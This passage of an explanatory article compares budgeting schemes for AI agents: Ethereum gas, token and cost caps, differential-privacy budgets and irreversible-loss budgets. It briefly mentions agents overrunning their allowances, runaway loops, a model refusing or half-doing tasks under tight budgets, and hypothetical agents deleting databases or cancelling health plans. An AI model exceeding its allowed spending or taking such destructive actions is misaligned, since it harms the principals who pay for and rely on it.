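Gas also combines different resources in one number. A computation occupies nodes only briefly, but they must keep stored data indefinitely. Ethereum has metered blobs, which are large packets of data that nodes delete after a few weeks, separately since 2024. EIP-8037 would also divide ordinary gas into execution gas, for computing, and state gas, for adding permanent data.

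This change is not yet in force on the main network. *EIP-7773* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2024), the official list of changes in the Glamsterdam upgrade, shows that the upgrade started on the Sepolia test network on 6 October 2026 but gives no date for the main network. Developers postponed a second test, on the Hoodi network, to investigate EIP-8037 (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim*). They have since rescheduled it for 15 December with the new prices unchanged (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*).

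Silva and colleagues derive a price for storage from the data growth the network can tolerate, which they set at 120 GiB a year. They assume 2,628,000 blocks a year, each with a limit of 150 million gas, half of it used for storage. Dividing the year's storage gas by the permitted growth in bytes gives about 1,530 gas per byte. A new 64-byte entry would cost 97,920 gas, almost five times the present charge.

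At that price, a single meter would make the transaction cap limit new contracts to about 7.5 kilobytes. Silva and colleagues therefore apply the cap only to execution gas. The sender still sets one gas limit, but any gas above the cap goes into a reserve that can be used only for storage. Storage uses the reserve first and then ordinary gas, while computation can use only ordinary gas. Zhu and Wang's separate budgets for agents allow no exchange by default, but a company could adopt a similar one-way rule, such as letting an agent trade an unused order for more searches but not searches for more orders.

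The two kinds of gas also behave differently when one contract calls another. The caller must keep back one sixty-fourth of its ordinary gas, but the whole storage reserve passes to the called contract and returns afterwards. If the called contract reverses its own changes, the caller recovers the gas charged for storage, because the network kept no new data. It doesn't recover the gas charged for computing, because the nodes did that work. Any budget could sensibly use the same test for refunds and return a charge only if what was charged for never happened.

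These returns have been hard to get right even in a system with exact rules. In September 2026, *glamsterdam devnet 9*, a planning note for a test network, still listed unfinished corrections to how state gas passes back from a called contract to its caller. Silva and colleagues also warn about services that bundle several users' operations into one transaction. The operations share a storage reserve, so a refund from one user's operation can cover another's without appearing in the gas readings the service uses to divide the bill. Similarly, sub-agents drawing on a shared pool could stay within the total, but the company might be unable to tell which of them had spent it.

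### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

An orchestrator can't foresee how many steps a sub-agent will take, much as an Ethereum node can't foresee how many steps a contract will take. Ethereum's solution also suits chains of agents. The surrounding system counts the steps, takes each sub-agent's allowance out of its parent's, and returns what is left to the parent.

Agents, however, lack an exact, public measure like Ethereum's gas. Every node that runs the same transaction from the same starting state calculates the same gas total, so anyone can check a charge against the published gas schedule. A language model may take different steps each time it attempts a task, and there is no agreed standard for how much of an agent's budget sending an email or ordering a desk should use.

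The bigger difference is that Ethereum can completely reverse an unfinished transaction. Messages between contracts exist only inside Ethereum, as the *Ethereum Whitepaper* points out, so the network can discard them along with everything they caused. An agent's email or payment reaches people and systems that its software does not control. If the laptop agent submits a non-cancellable order and then uses up its computing allowance before reporting back, its software can restore the agent's files, but the supplier will still deliver the laptops.

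Copying Ethereum's treatment of failure would make this worse. If the ledger returned the order to the budget because the agent's run had failed, the company could end up with four orders instead of three. The ledger should return it only when the supplier confirms that no order exists.

Stopping halfway is dangerous for the same reason. The withdrawal attack that fails on Ethereum could succeed against an agent that pays an invoice and then marks it as paid. If the agent runs out of budget between the two steps, the next agent may pay the invoice again. Before an agent takes the first irreversible step, the system should check that the budget also covers the steps that must follow it.

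Even Ethereum reverses only computations that fail. If someone sends ether to the wrong address and the transaction succeeds, the gas system doesn't return it. The gas charge also doesn't depend on the size of the mistake. Under EIP-150, a call that transfers ether costs extra, but the surcharge is the same for any amount above zero. *On-Chain versus Off-Chain Computation, Turing Completeness and Zero Knowledge Proofs*, a post on the blog Continuations, argues that gas limits how long a contract runs, but that the more pressing concern is what the contract will do to the rest of the system.

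State gas comes closer to measuring consequences because it charges for lasting changes, but it measures those changes in bytes. An entry recording who owns a building therefore uses as much gas as one recording who owns a chair. A budget modelled on gas would also fail to reflect the consequences of decisions in the purchasing example. An agent that compared two hundred quotes and bought nothing would use far more of the budget than one that accepted the first quote and committed the company to a van it didn't need.

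## The case for budgets of tokens, calls and money

Advocates of resource budgets would meter the tokens, calls to models and tools, working time and money that agents use. Providers already count tokens for billing, and according to Anthropic, each run of an agent built with its software ends with a message that includes the token usage and cost. A company can therefore start metering without first deciding how serious each action is. An agent also needs another model call for almost every step, so cutting off those calls stops it whatever it is doing.

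Resource budgets are most obviously useful against runaway loops. Ye and Tan describe a research system with four agents, two of which spent eleven days in late 2025 asking each other for clarification, at a cost of $47,000. Both agents presumably had permission to ask each other questions, so narrower permissions would not have helped. *Budgets*, Avilla's (2026) guide for Anthropic's customers, gives more ordinary examples, such as a coding agent that retries an unreliable test until morning.

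Billing data arrives too late to control an agent's spending. Amazon Web Services (AWS) records a model call within minutes, but the call's cost appears in the billing data a day later, according to InfoQ (2026). Even an automatic cut-off based on billing can take hours, long enough for someone with a stolen key to run up a $14,000 bill. The AWS guidance page *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* instead recommends that developers check limits before each call, set separate limits for each reasoning cycle, task and day, and enforce them outside the agent's own control loop.

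### The seven parts of an Agent Contract

Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts are the most complete proposal of this kind. They write a contract as

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

The table applies it to an agent that compares laptop prices.

| Part | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The input | A list of required features |
| O | The output and its minimum quality | A table of at least five quotes |
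| S | The tools and skills the agent may use | Web search, but no payment tool |
| R | The resources it may consume | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls and $5 |
| T | The time allowed | 30 minutes from the start |
| Φ | The conditions for success | Every quote is in stock |
| Ψ | The conditions for stopping | A limit reached, a cancellation or a fatal error |

Reaching any one resource limit ends the contract, so an agent that has used all 50 of its calls must stop even if it has 60,000 tokens left.

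When several agents share a budget B of some resource, Ye and Tan require that

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

where each c is the amount one agent has consumed. To split the budget by difficulty, the orchestrator sets aside the reserve and gives agent j the share

bⱼ = (ωⱼ / Σω) × (B − reserve)

where ωⱼ is the estimated difficulty of that agent's task and Σω is the sum of the estimates. With 100,000 tokens, a 10 per cent reserve and difficulties of 4, 3 and 2, the agents get 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000. If the first finishes after using 25,000, its other 15,000 join the reserve, and the orchestrator has 25,000 to give to an agent that needs more.

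A single model call can still overrun the budget, because the monitoring software can measure what a call used only after it returns. By then it can only block the next call. Telling agents their limits does not reliably prevent overruns. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight limits stated in their prompts.

### What Agent Contracts achieved in tests

Ye and Tan tested the contracts with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models, which are now old. In the first experiment, one agent wrote code and another tested it and asked for revisions. The pair attempted each of 70 programming problems twice. With a contract, they had 50,000 tokens, three rounds of revision and running updates on their usage. Without one, they had six rounds, no token limit and no updates.

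The contracts cut average token use by 90 per cent, from 34,606 to 3,461. The agents solved 37 of the 70 problems (52.9 per cent) with contracts and 42 (60.0 per cent) without them. That difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to show that the limits did no harm.

The token cap can't have produced the saving. Ye and Tan report so little variation among the contracted runs that none can have used more than about 30,000 tokens, well below the cap of 50,000. The saving must have come from the limit on rounds, the running updates or both. The uncontracted runs varied enormously, which suggests a few very long ones raised their average.

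The second experiment tested delegation. An orchestrator divided up to 100,000 tokens among a researcher, an analyst and a report writer, who worked through 50 topics. Ye and Tan report no violations of conservation in the 50 runs. But in one run, an agent allowed 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system halted it.

Both statements can be true because one refers to the tokens allocated and the other to the tokens used. Before work began, the orchestrator's software checked that the three allowances added up to no more than the budget, and it rejected any division that didn't pass. The perfect score therefore shows that the orchestrator never allocated more tokens than it had. An agent can still exceed its allowance, because one that has used 39,000 of its 40,000 tokens can start another call. If that call takes 17,000, the agent ends at 56,000.

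Such an overrun can break the limit on total consumption without breaking the rule on allowances. If the other two agents had received the remaining 60,000 tokens and used them all, the total would have been 116,000. Even the largest reserve that Ye and Tan suggest, 15 per cent, would have fallen 1,000 tokens short of covering the excess. Capping the length of each call would help more, because the system could then calculate beforehand the most that one call could add.

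Limits can also reduce quality. Ye and Tan gave an agent 50 logic puzzles under three kinds of contract. It solved 70 per cent with a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning, and 86 per cent with 90 seconds and a moderate amount of reasoning.

### Sixty-three overspending incidents

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents of overspending by agents from public bug reports on 21 open-source projects. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. One user of Anthropic's coding tool spent $235 in four days because the tool kept summarising its own conversation. In another case, a single image encoded as text came to more than 254,000 tokens. Developers often fixed these bugs within days, but Khan found no case in which anyone prevented the overspending before a user paid for it.

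Khan's catalogue has 110 entries, including feature requests and gaps that developers acknowledged. Retry loops account for 27 entries and delegation to several agents for 11, but a second reader often sorted the entries differently. Khan found the entries by searching for terms such as "budget" and "runaway", so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is. Khan also checked 20 popular projects chosen without those terms and found similar reports in 12, although only one person classified them.

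### Budgets that a program cannot copy

The delegation failures often come from a bug in the program that tracks the budget. If the budget is an ordinary number, a programmer can accidentally copy it to two sub-agents, and each may spend all of it. Khan prevents this with affine types, whose values a program can move but not copy. After a move, the value's old name no longer works. The programming language Rust already treats many values this way, and its compiler refuses to build a program that breaks the rule.

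Suppose an orchestrator has a budget of $1 and splits it into 70 cents and 30 cents. The split uses up the original dollar, so the orchestrator can't also spend it. It moves the 30 cents to a sub-agent and keeps working with the 70. When the sub-agent returns 10 unspent cents, the orchestrator merges them with its own remainder. The purses in the earlier section also prevent duplication, but they do so at run time.

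The program still enforces the spending limit by subtracting from a record of the budget before each call and refusing the call if too little remains. The affine type protects only that record.

"Affine" means that a program may use a value at most once, and may discard it unused. If a sub-agent fails and its program drops the 10 cents, that money is lost. Khan's types guarantee that nobody duplicates budget, which is weaker than conservation, because the amounts held and spent can add up to less than the principal issued. A linear type would require the program to use every value exactly once. Khan decided against this because programmers would need extra code wherever a task might fail, and a lost budget can only cause underspending.

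### Three sub-agents and one balance

Khan tested the most common delegation mistake with three sub-agents that ran at the same time and shared a budget of 60 units, each unit worth a thousandth of a cent. Before calling the model, each sub-agent checked whether the balance covered an estimated cost of 31 units, and it recorded the actual cost of 23 units after the call. In all 30 runs, all three checked before any had recorded a cost, so all three went ahead and spent a total of 69 units.

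Khan compared this code with three disciplined alternatives: a Python counter that reserves the money while other sub-agents wait, the same design in Rust, and the affine budget split equally, which Khan ran at two budget sizes.

| Design | Budget | Sub-agents that ran | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated counter | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Locked counter, Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
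| Locked counter, Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 (shorter prompt) | 0 of 30 |
| Affine split | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Affine split | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The 30 repetitions were almost identical by design, so they show how the mistake works but not how often it happens in practice. The uncoordinated code would have stayed within a budget of 100, so a programmer could test it with a generous budget and never notice the fault.

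The safe versions did less work. Two calls would have used 46 units, within the budget of 60, but reserving 31 units for each would have exceeded it. The affine split gave each sub-agent 20 units, too few for any of them to start.

Careful programmers can get the same protection without affine types. In another of Khan's tests, the affine budget, a locked Python counter and Agent Contracts all stayed within the limit. With the affine budget, though, the faulty version won't compile, so nobody has to remember the lock. That helps only new programs written in Rust, and none of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses it. The protection also works only within one running program. Agents on several machines need a shared reservation service that can handle lost replies and late completion.

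### The price of reserving enough

The program makes a reservation before the model answers, so the reservation must cover the worst case. Khan's default method works from the length of the prompt and the longest permitted answer, and typically reserves four to six times what the call actually costs. In Khan's example, a company that prepays for 1,000 sessions a day at an average cost of 50 cents each would have to commit about $3,000 a day for $500 of use.

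The program returns the excess after each call, but until then no other agent can use it. Khan tried the library in an existing agent framework, with a budget of 5 cents for 40 small tasks. It completed 22 and refused the other 18 after spending 4.04 cents. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost so far, but it no longer covered a full reservation. A better estimator reduces the typical reservation to about twice the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brings the reservation close to the actual cost, but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call.

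Khan's proof that spending stays within the budget assumes that the provider never bills for more output than the caller's limit allows. Khan says this assumption fails for reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden tokens before they answer. Customers pay for these hidden tokens, and there can be 5 to 50 times as many as visible ones. For such models, Khan therefore recommends relying first on the provider's controls and treating the budget as a secondary safeguard.

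That exception now looks too broad. OpenAI says that its limit on output tokens includes reasoning, and Anthropic calls its equivalent a hard cap on thinking and response text together. Under those rules, a program can restore the bound by reserving the full output limit for every call. That reservation could be too small in an older configuration because, according to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, the thinking budget could exceed the output limit when a model reasoned between tool calls.

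However, reserving tokens for hidden reasoning increases the waste. OpenAI says that a model may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and suggests initially reserving at least 25,000 for reasoning and output. If the limit is too low, the model can use it all on reasoning, and the customer pays for a call that produces no visible answer.

A budget also depends on honest usage reports, because a ledger can be consistent and still record the wrong amount spent. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the true cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their budgets. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded its budget, by an average of 138 per cent. Checking the records against the actual bill after every three calls reduced the average overrun to 23 per cent.

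### What products enforce now

In January 2026, Ye and Tan compared eight popular agent frameworks and found that all could limit rounds and running time, but none offered a cost budget or a conservation rule for delegated work. Some products now enforce a shared limit.

Docker's *Budget* documentation for its agent tool describes caps on money, tokens and working time. Developers can set one budget for a whole run and add named budgets for particular agents. Agents with the same named budget share one balance, so two agents on a 3-cent budget can't spend 3 cents each.

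Docker's software checks the limits between turns and lets a turn in progress finish. It can't count the cost of a model if it has no price for it, but it warns the user. Restarting the program resets the counters, even if the agent resumes an old conversation. A company that needs a lasting limit must keep its own record of spending.

Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap shared by all the agents in a session. The cap covers model tokens, web searches and running time at list prices. The platform checks the total before each model request, so a session with a 50-cent cap might end at 53 cents. Each agent working in parallel can finish one request after the session passes the cap, and the possible excess therefore grows with the number of agents.

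Docker's software ends a run that reaches its budget, while Anthropic's platform pauses the session until the customer raises or removes the cap. During the pause, Anthropic's platform still accepts the results of tool calls already under way. This reduces the danger of stopping halfway, since a record of a completed payment can still reach the session.

Anthropic also lets customers set a budget on a deployment, which starts sessions automatically. Each session gets the full cap, so ten sessions with a $20 cap can spend about $200. The product therefore follows the conservation rule within a session, where the budget is shared, but not across a deployment's sessions.

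Anthropic also has an advisory token budget, described in *Task budgets*. The model can see a countdown of tokens and use it to pace itself, but may exceed the budget to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. If the budget is far too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, the model may refuse the task or do only part of it.

### Cheap actions with serious consequences

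The main objection to resource budgets, which also applies to gas, is that the resources an action uses are a poor measure of its consequences. An agent can write a command to delete a customer database in a few dozen tokens, for a fraction of a cent. Reading a thousand pages of documentation might cost several dollars and harm nobody. A budget small enough to prevent the deletion would also prevent almost all useful work.

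Docker's dollar cap applies to the cost of model responses, and Anthropic's applies to the cost of running the session. Neither necessarily measures what an agent spends for its principal. If the purchasing agent orders a $40,000 van through a supplier's website, the order reduces either budget only by the cost of the tokens needed to fill in the form.

Resource budgets may even discourage caution, because an agent uses up its budget when it checks its work. An agent that reads a contract twice before signing it uses more tokens than one that signs immediately. In Ye and Tan's puzzles, the agent made more mistakes when it had less time and reasoning, which is some evidence for this concern.

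Defenders reply that a budget covers more than consumption. In Ye and Tan's contracts, the resources in R are separate from the tools in S, so an agent hired to analyse data can't make payments however many tokens it has left. Khan likewise presents spending caps as an addition to safety controls and protection against malicious inputs. Docker's tool lets users require confirmation before tool calls, and its *Tips & Best Practices* recommends automatic approval only in settings such as automated testing or for agents with safe, read-only tools.

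The reply is sound, and it narrows the claim. Token and cost caps protect well against runaway loops and large bills, but other controls have to limit the damage an agent can do. Ye and Tan's framework could include one of those controls as another resource limit, such as a maximum of three calls to the ordering tool. That cap would stop a fourth order, but an order for pens would still count the same as an order for vans.

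## Privacy budgets: adding up small losses to a fixed limit

A privacy budget limits how much a series of published statistics can reveal about any one person. It therefore limits a harm, whereas token and gas limits cap the resources an action uses. Each statistic uses some of the budget, and when none is left, the organisation that holds the data stops answering questions about it. These budgets are part of differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to each answer.

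### Why harmless answers add up

Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes an employer that pays for its staff's health care and can see how many of them are receiving cancer treatment. The count names nobody, but if it rises from 12 to 13 on the day a new employee joins, the employer can work out that the new employee has cancer. Neither count reveals this on its own, so a rule that checked each release separately would allow both.

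Differential privacy compares two datasets, x and x′, which are identical except that one of them also contains one extra person's record. Let M be the procedure that produces an answer, noise included. M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible answers,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0, the answers don't depend on the data. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11.

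Differential privacy still permits general inferences about a person. If a survey finds that nurses often have bad backs, people may guess that Alice, a nurse, has one too, whether or not she took part. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, distinguish such inferences from those that are possible only because Alice's own record is in the data. Differential privacy limits the second kind, whatever an attacker already knows.

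### One noisy count

One person can change a count by at most one, so adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε is enough to make the count ε-differentially private. This noise is a random number that is equally likely to be positive or negative and is usually small. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the answer is off by 2 on average.

Suppose the system reports 15 after rounding. The chance of that result is 5.6 per cent if the true count is 12 and 9.3 per cent if it is 13. The second chance is about 1.65 (e^0.5) times the first, which is the largest ratio the definition allows. An employer who knew that 12 other people were in treatment, and had put the chance that the new employee was too at 50 per cent, would now raise it to 62 per cent.

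Noise alone doesn't protect the employee for long. If the employer asked ten times, with fresh noise added each time, and saw only high answers, the ratio would reach e⁵, or about 148, and the employer could be 99 per cent sure.

### How to add the losses

The noise in each answer is independent, so the ratios multiply and the exponents add:

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ × … × e^εₖ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ)

This property, called sequential composition, lets designers budget privacy loss. Steinke compares the budget to money that a designer divides among the parts of a system. A part with a larger share gives more accurate answers but leaves less for the others. To answer 100 questions within a total ε of 1, a designer could allow 0.01 for each, but each answer would need noise of scale 100.

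The total also holds if an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, or if several analysts pool what they have learned.

Losses don't add when the questions concern different people. Suppose a company publishes a count for each of its two offices, each with an ε of 0.5. If nobody works in both, each person affects only one count, so the total is 0.5. Under this rule, called parallel composition, the total is the largest single ε. For anyone who did work in both offices, the two losses would add up to 1.

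For long series of questions, the plain sum is pessimistic. Steinke shows that the worst case can arise only if the noise in every answer falls on the same side. With 100 answers, the chance of that is less than one in 10³⁰. Analysts can get a much lower total by accepting a tiny probability δ, roughly the chance that the loss exceeds the stated ε. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give the standard formula, called advanced composition, for k queries that each have the same ε:

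total = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

When ε is small, the second term dominates, and it grows with the square root of k rather than with k.

*Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) measures privacy loss with a series of averages instead of the worst ratio. Each average gives a different weight to rare bad outcomes. Losses add up separately for each average, and the analyst converts the totals to ε and δ only at the end. This works especially well for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, where one number, ρ (rho), describes all the averages. For a count with noise of standard deviation σ, ρ is 1/(2σ²), and the ρ values of successive counts add up.

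The table compares the totals for 100 counts, each with the same amount of noise, a standard deviation of about 14. With Laplace noise at that level, each count has an ε of 0.1.

| Method of accounting | Noise | δ | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Laplace | 0 | 10 |
| Advanced composition | Laplace | One in a million | 6.3 |
| Rényi | Laplace | One in a million | 5.5 |
| Rényi | Gaussian | One in a million | 4.0 |

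The first three rows describe the same answers, which reveal the same information. Some methods bound that information more tightly than others, so two correct ledgers can show different balances. For fewer than 35 of these counts, the plain sum gives a lower total than advanced composition.

Once the system has released an answer, further computation on it, such as rounding it, charting it or combining it with other data, does not increase the ε, because the computation uses only the noisy answer and not the original records. This property is called post-processing. Rereading the first answer therefore uses none of the budget, but asking the same question again with fresh noise uses another ε.

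### Choosing queries along the way

Advanced composition assumes that the number of queries and the ε of each are fixed in advance. Analysts and agents often choose both as they go. Rogers and colleagues propose two tools for this situation. A privacy filter starts with a total budget and halts the analysis before the loss exceeds it. A privacy odometer has no preset budget and reports an upper bound on the loss so far.

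Adding up the ε of each query gives a valid bound for both filters and odometers. But Rogers and colleagues show that putting the same numbers into the advanced composition formula does not always give one. They built a valid filter with a somewhat higher total, and proved that an odometer can't always match that filter. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) later gave filters as tight as advanced composition.

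The most exact accounting, which describes each query by a full distribution of possible losses instead of a single number, is harder to adapt. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter that simply compares these exact totals with the budget can allow more privacy loss than the budget permits. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) also finds that such filters can fail.

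The problem arises when two second queries would each fit the budget, but neither is worse than the other in every respect. An analyst who chooses between them after seeing the first answer can cause a greater loss than choosing either one beforehand. This can't happen when each loss is a single number, because one is always larger. Regehr and colleagues also show that the excess is limited, and note that running queries at the same time adds no loss under the common definitions.

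An orchestrator also chooses its next step after seeing the last result. Before replacing plain addition with a more generous formula, its company would need a proof that the formula still holds when steps are chosen this way.

### A scheduler for privacy

*Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2021) presents PrivateKube, an extension of Kubernetes, a widely used system for assigning jobs to computers. PrivateKube also assigns privacy budget to jobs that train machine-learning models on personal data, because a trained model can leak individual records. Unlike a processor, which is free again when a job ends, privacy budget can't be reused.

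PrivateKube divides the data into blocks that don't overlap, such as one for each day, and gives every block the full budget. Parallel composition justifies this, but it means that with daily blocks, the limit applies separately to what a person did on each day. Protecting everything a person ever did is harder, because new models keep training on data from the same people.

For each block, the ledger maintains

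locked + unlocked + allocated + consumed = total

The locked part is reserved for later jobs. Each of the first N jobs to request a block unlocks 1/N of the block's budget, so the earliest jobs can't take everything. A job then receives either all the budget it requested or none, because a model trained with too little budget may be useless. Within a job, the programmer divides the budget among the steps. In an example that classifies product reviews, text preparation gets 25 per cent, training 50 per cent and evaluation 25 per cent.

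In PrivateKube, a job must reserve its allocation of the privacy budget before it reads the data, and record the budget as consumed before it publishes the model. If the job fails before publishing anything, PrivateKube can return the unused allocation.

The ledger doesn't add the noise, however. Luo and colleagues assume that programmers write their training code correctly and don't read data after a refusal. Faulty code could expose far more than its recorded ε. A composition theorem holds even with hostile analysts, but only if the system answering them is trustworthy.

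### Dividing the 2020 census budget

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to publish the 2020 data that states use to draw voting districts. A policy committee controlled the total privacy budget and how it was divided, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). The final total was ρ = 2.63, with 2.56 for data about people and 0.07 for data about housing.

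The Bureau split the budget for people among six geographic levels. The smallest is the census block, often a single city block. Each person appears once at every level, so the privacy losses from different levels add up. Places on the same level don't overlap, so each place can use the level's full share. The table uses figures from Abowd and colleagues to compare the final split with a trial version the Bureau released in April 2021.

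| Level | Trial share (total ρ = 1.05) | Final share (total ρ = 2.56) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| State | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| County | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| Tract | 5.0% | 16.8% |
| Block group | 16.8% | 30.6% |
| Block | 50.7% | 4.0% |

The total budget more than doubled, but the amount allocated to blocks fell from about 0.53 to 0.10. Abowd and colleagues say this better protected information about where people live, which depends mainly on the block level. Someone looking only at the totals would have concluded that all protection had weakened.

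The Bureau published exact state populations outside the budget, because they determine how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives. It also published the exact number of housing units in each block. Abowd and colleagues explain that an exact figure amounts to an infinite privacy loss, so they left these figures out of the total of 2.63. *Census TopDown* (2022), an outside study of redistricting, called the system's overall guarantees "poorly understood".

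The noise also produced impossible results, such as negative numbers of people. The Bureau's software adjusted the noisy counts to whole numbers of zero or more that agreed across levels. Because this was post-processing, it used no budget, but it slightly overstated the populations of small blocks and understated those of large ones.

### The dispute over how much loss to allow

The mathematics gives the total loss from a set of releases but doesn't determine how much loss is acceptable. The Census Bureau changed its limit several times. A trial in 2019 used a total ε of 6, with δ = 0. Later versions, with δ set at one in ten billion, used a total ε of 4.4 in late 2020 and 11.1 in April 2021. The final limit was a ρ of 2.63, which converts to an ε of about 18.2 at the same δ.

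An ε of 18.2 allows a ratio of about 80 million. This makes the risk look greater than it is, because the ratio is a worst case across all the levels together, and Abowd and colleagues warn against judging ρ by any single pair of ε and δ. Still, it's hard to see what an ordinary respondent could conclude from the number.

The Bureau's staff looked for the smallest budget that would make the data accurate enough. They didn't derive the total from a judgement about how much harm people should have to accept. They wanted the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population to be within five percentage points of the original figure in at least 95 per cent of places with 500 or more people. Other users then asked for more accuracy, and the budget rose. In a later test, raising ρ by 10 per cent reduced errors by only about 3 per cent. Abowd and colleagues found "very little guidance" in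 earlier research on how to make these trade-offs. NIST, the US standards agency, has since published guidelines for evaluating claims about differential privacy, and says that a lack of standards still makes the technique harder to use.

In June 2026 the US government rejected the method for new statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids adding noise. The agencies must instead make figures less detailed ("coarsening") or, as a last resort, withhold them. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust, but acknowledges that the permitted methods may reduce the data available for small areas and groups.

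In *An American privacy emergency*, Dwork (2026) argues that coarsening can fail to protect confidentiality even as it makes statistics less useful. In an example from that article, the towns of North Bend and South Bend each have one brewery and one bottling company. Suppose the published totals are 15 employees in North Bend's two firms, 28 in South Bend's, 30 in the two breweries, 13 in the two bottling companies, and 18 in the two publicly owned firms, which are North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler. Every total covers two firms, so none directly reveals the size of either. But the three totals that include North Bend's brewery add up to 63. Subtracting the 43 people who work in all four firms leaves 20, which is twice the brewery's staff, so it employs 10.

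APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), written for people who use public data, predicts that the order will lead to less privacy, less usable data, or both. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), John Abowd said most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting redistricting data unusable.

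The dispute is mainly about how much accuracy to give up for privacy, and no composition theorem can settle that. A company with a perfect ledger for its agents would face the same kind of argument over whether to allow three orders or thirty. But the ban also removes the means of adding up privacy losses. A coarsened figure has no random noise, so if one person's record can change it, it has no finite ε to add to a total.

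### What decisions would need in place of the theorem and the noise

Suppose an orchestrator has a privacy budget of ε = 1 and gives 0.6 to one research agent and 0.4 to another. Even if an attacker controls both agents, chooses their questions and pools the answers, the total privacy loss stays within 1. A budget of three orders has no such guarantee, because it doesn't limit how much damage the orders can do.

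For the charges to add up to an upper limit on the harm from any combination of actions, each charge would have to cover the most harm that its action could add, whatever else the agents had done. (Expected losses and failure probabilities can also be added, but their totals give weaker guarantees.) Such charges would often be too high to be useful. An email, for example, would have to be charged as if its sender had already read every confidential file in the company. A privacy system avoids this problem because the noise it adds to each answer keeps the charge small even if the attacker knows everything else.

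The noise also determines how much each query deducts from the budget, so nobody has to estimate it. A count has an ε of 0.1 because the system added noise of scale 10, whatever the analyst's motives. If only 0.05 is left, the system can double the noise and still answer. An agent's decision has no equivalent setting, because an action such as sending an email either happens or doesn't. A company that deducts 0.1 for an email is guessing, and the email system does nothing to enforce that figure.

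For some actions, other controls could partly replace the noise as a way to limit loss. A payment service could refuse anything over $500, a supplier could accept cancellations for 24 hours, or a file system could keep deleted files for a month. The company could then base its charge against the budget on a limit that a system outside the agent enforces. This would work for the purchasing agent's non-cancellable orders if the ordering service capped their price, though the cap would limit only the money spent. There is no comparable limit on the loss once a confidential document has left the company.

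Post-processing a private result uses no more of the privacy budget, but acting on that result can use more authority. Suppose an agent spends an ε of 0.5 on a noisy count of employees in cancer treatment, then cancels the company's health plan because the count suggests high costs. The cancellation reveals nothing more about any employee's record, so it correctly uses none of the privacy budget. But the employees lose their cover, so an authority budget would need a separate charge for cancelling the plan.

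## The case for budgets of irreversible loss

If the purchasing agent orders the wrong van, the company may get most of its money back by returning it. A loss budget charges the agent for the part the company can't get back, called the residual loss. Drafting an order that someone can delete would use none of the budget. Buying the van would use the amount the company would lose by returning it, and signing a five-year lease might use far more.

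Irreversible loss is a strong candidate for the budget's unit because it measures what the principal is worried about, unlike a count of orders or tokens. A loss budget also lets agents compare quotes and draft contracts freely, since that work can be discarded. An attacker gains nothing by splitting a large payment into small ones if each part uses its share of the budget. Financial firms already do something similar when they check a trade against the firm's total position as well as the trader's own limit.

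### How the Irreversibility Budget works

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler develop this idea in *The Irreversibility Budget*. They define the charge for an action e as

c_γ(e) = the γ-quantile of the residual loss from e

The charge is the smallest amount that the loss will not exceed with probability at least γ. If γ is 0.95, the loss should exceed the charge no more than one time in twenty.

In the main example, a company recovers 75 per cent of an order's value on average and loses the rest. In 95 cases out of 100 it loses no more than 52 per cent, so the charge is 0.52 times the price. A $50,000 order therefore uses $26,000 of the budget. A budget of $250,000 would allow nine such orders, compared with five if each counted at its full price.

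A trusted registry, not the agent, classifies each action by the tool, the address it contacts and the form of the request. If the registry can't identify an action, the system applies the largest charge among the classes that fit. The initial charges come from cautious limits in each tool's specification. Developers then adjust them by replaying past cases and checking receipts that show how much money was recovered.

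The system keeps a ledger for the agent, one for the workflow it belongs to, and one for the tenant, which is the organisation that owns the workflows. An order goes through these steps:

1. The pricing service calculates the charge c.
2. The system checks all three ledgers. If the amount reserved, the amount already committed and c together exceed the limit in any of them, it refuses the order.
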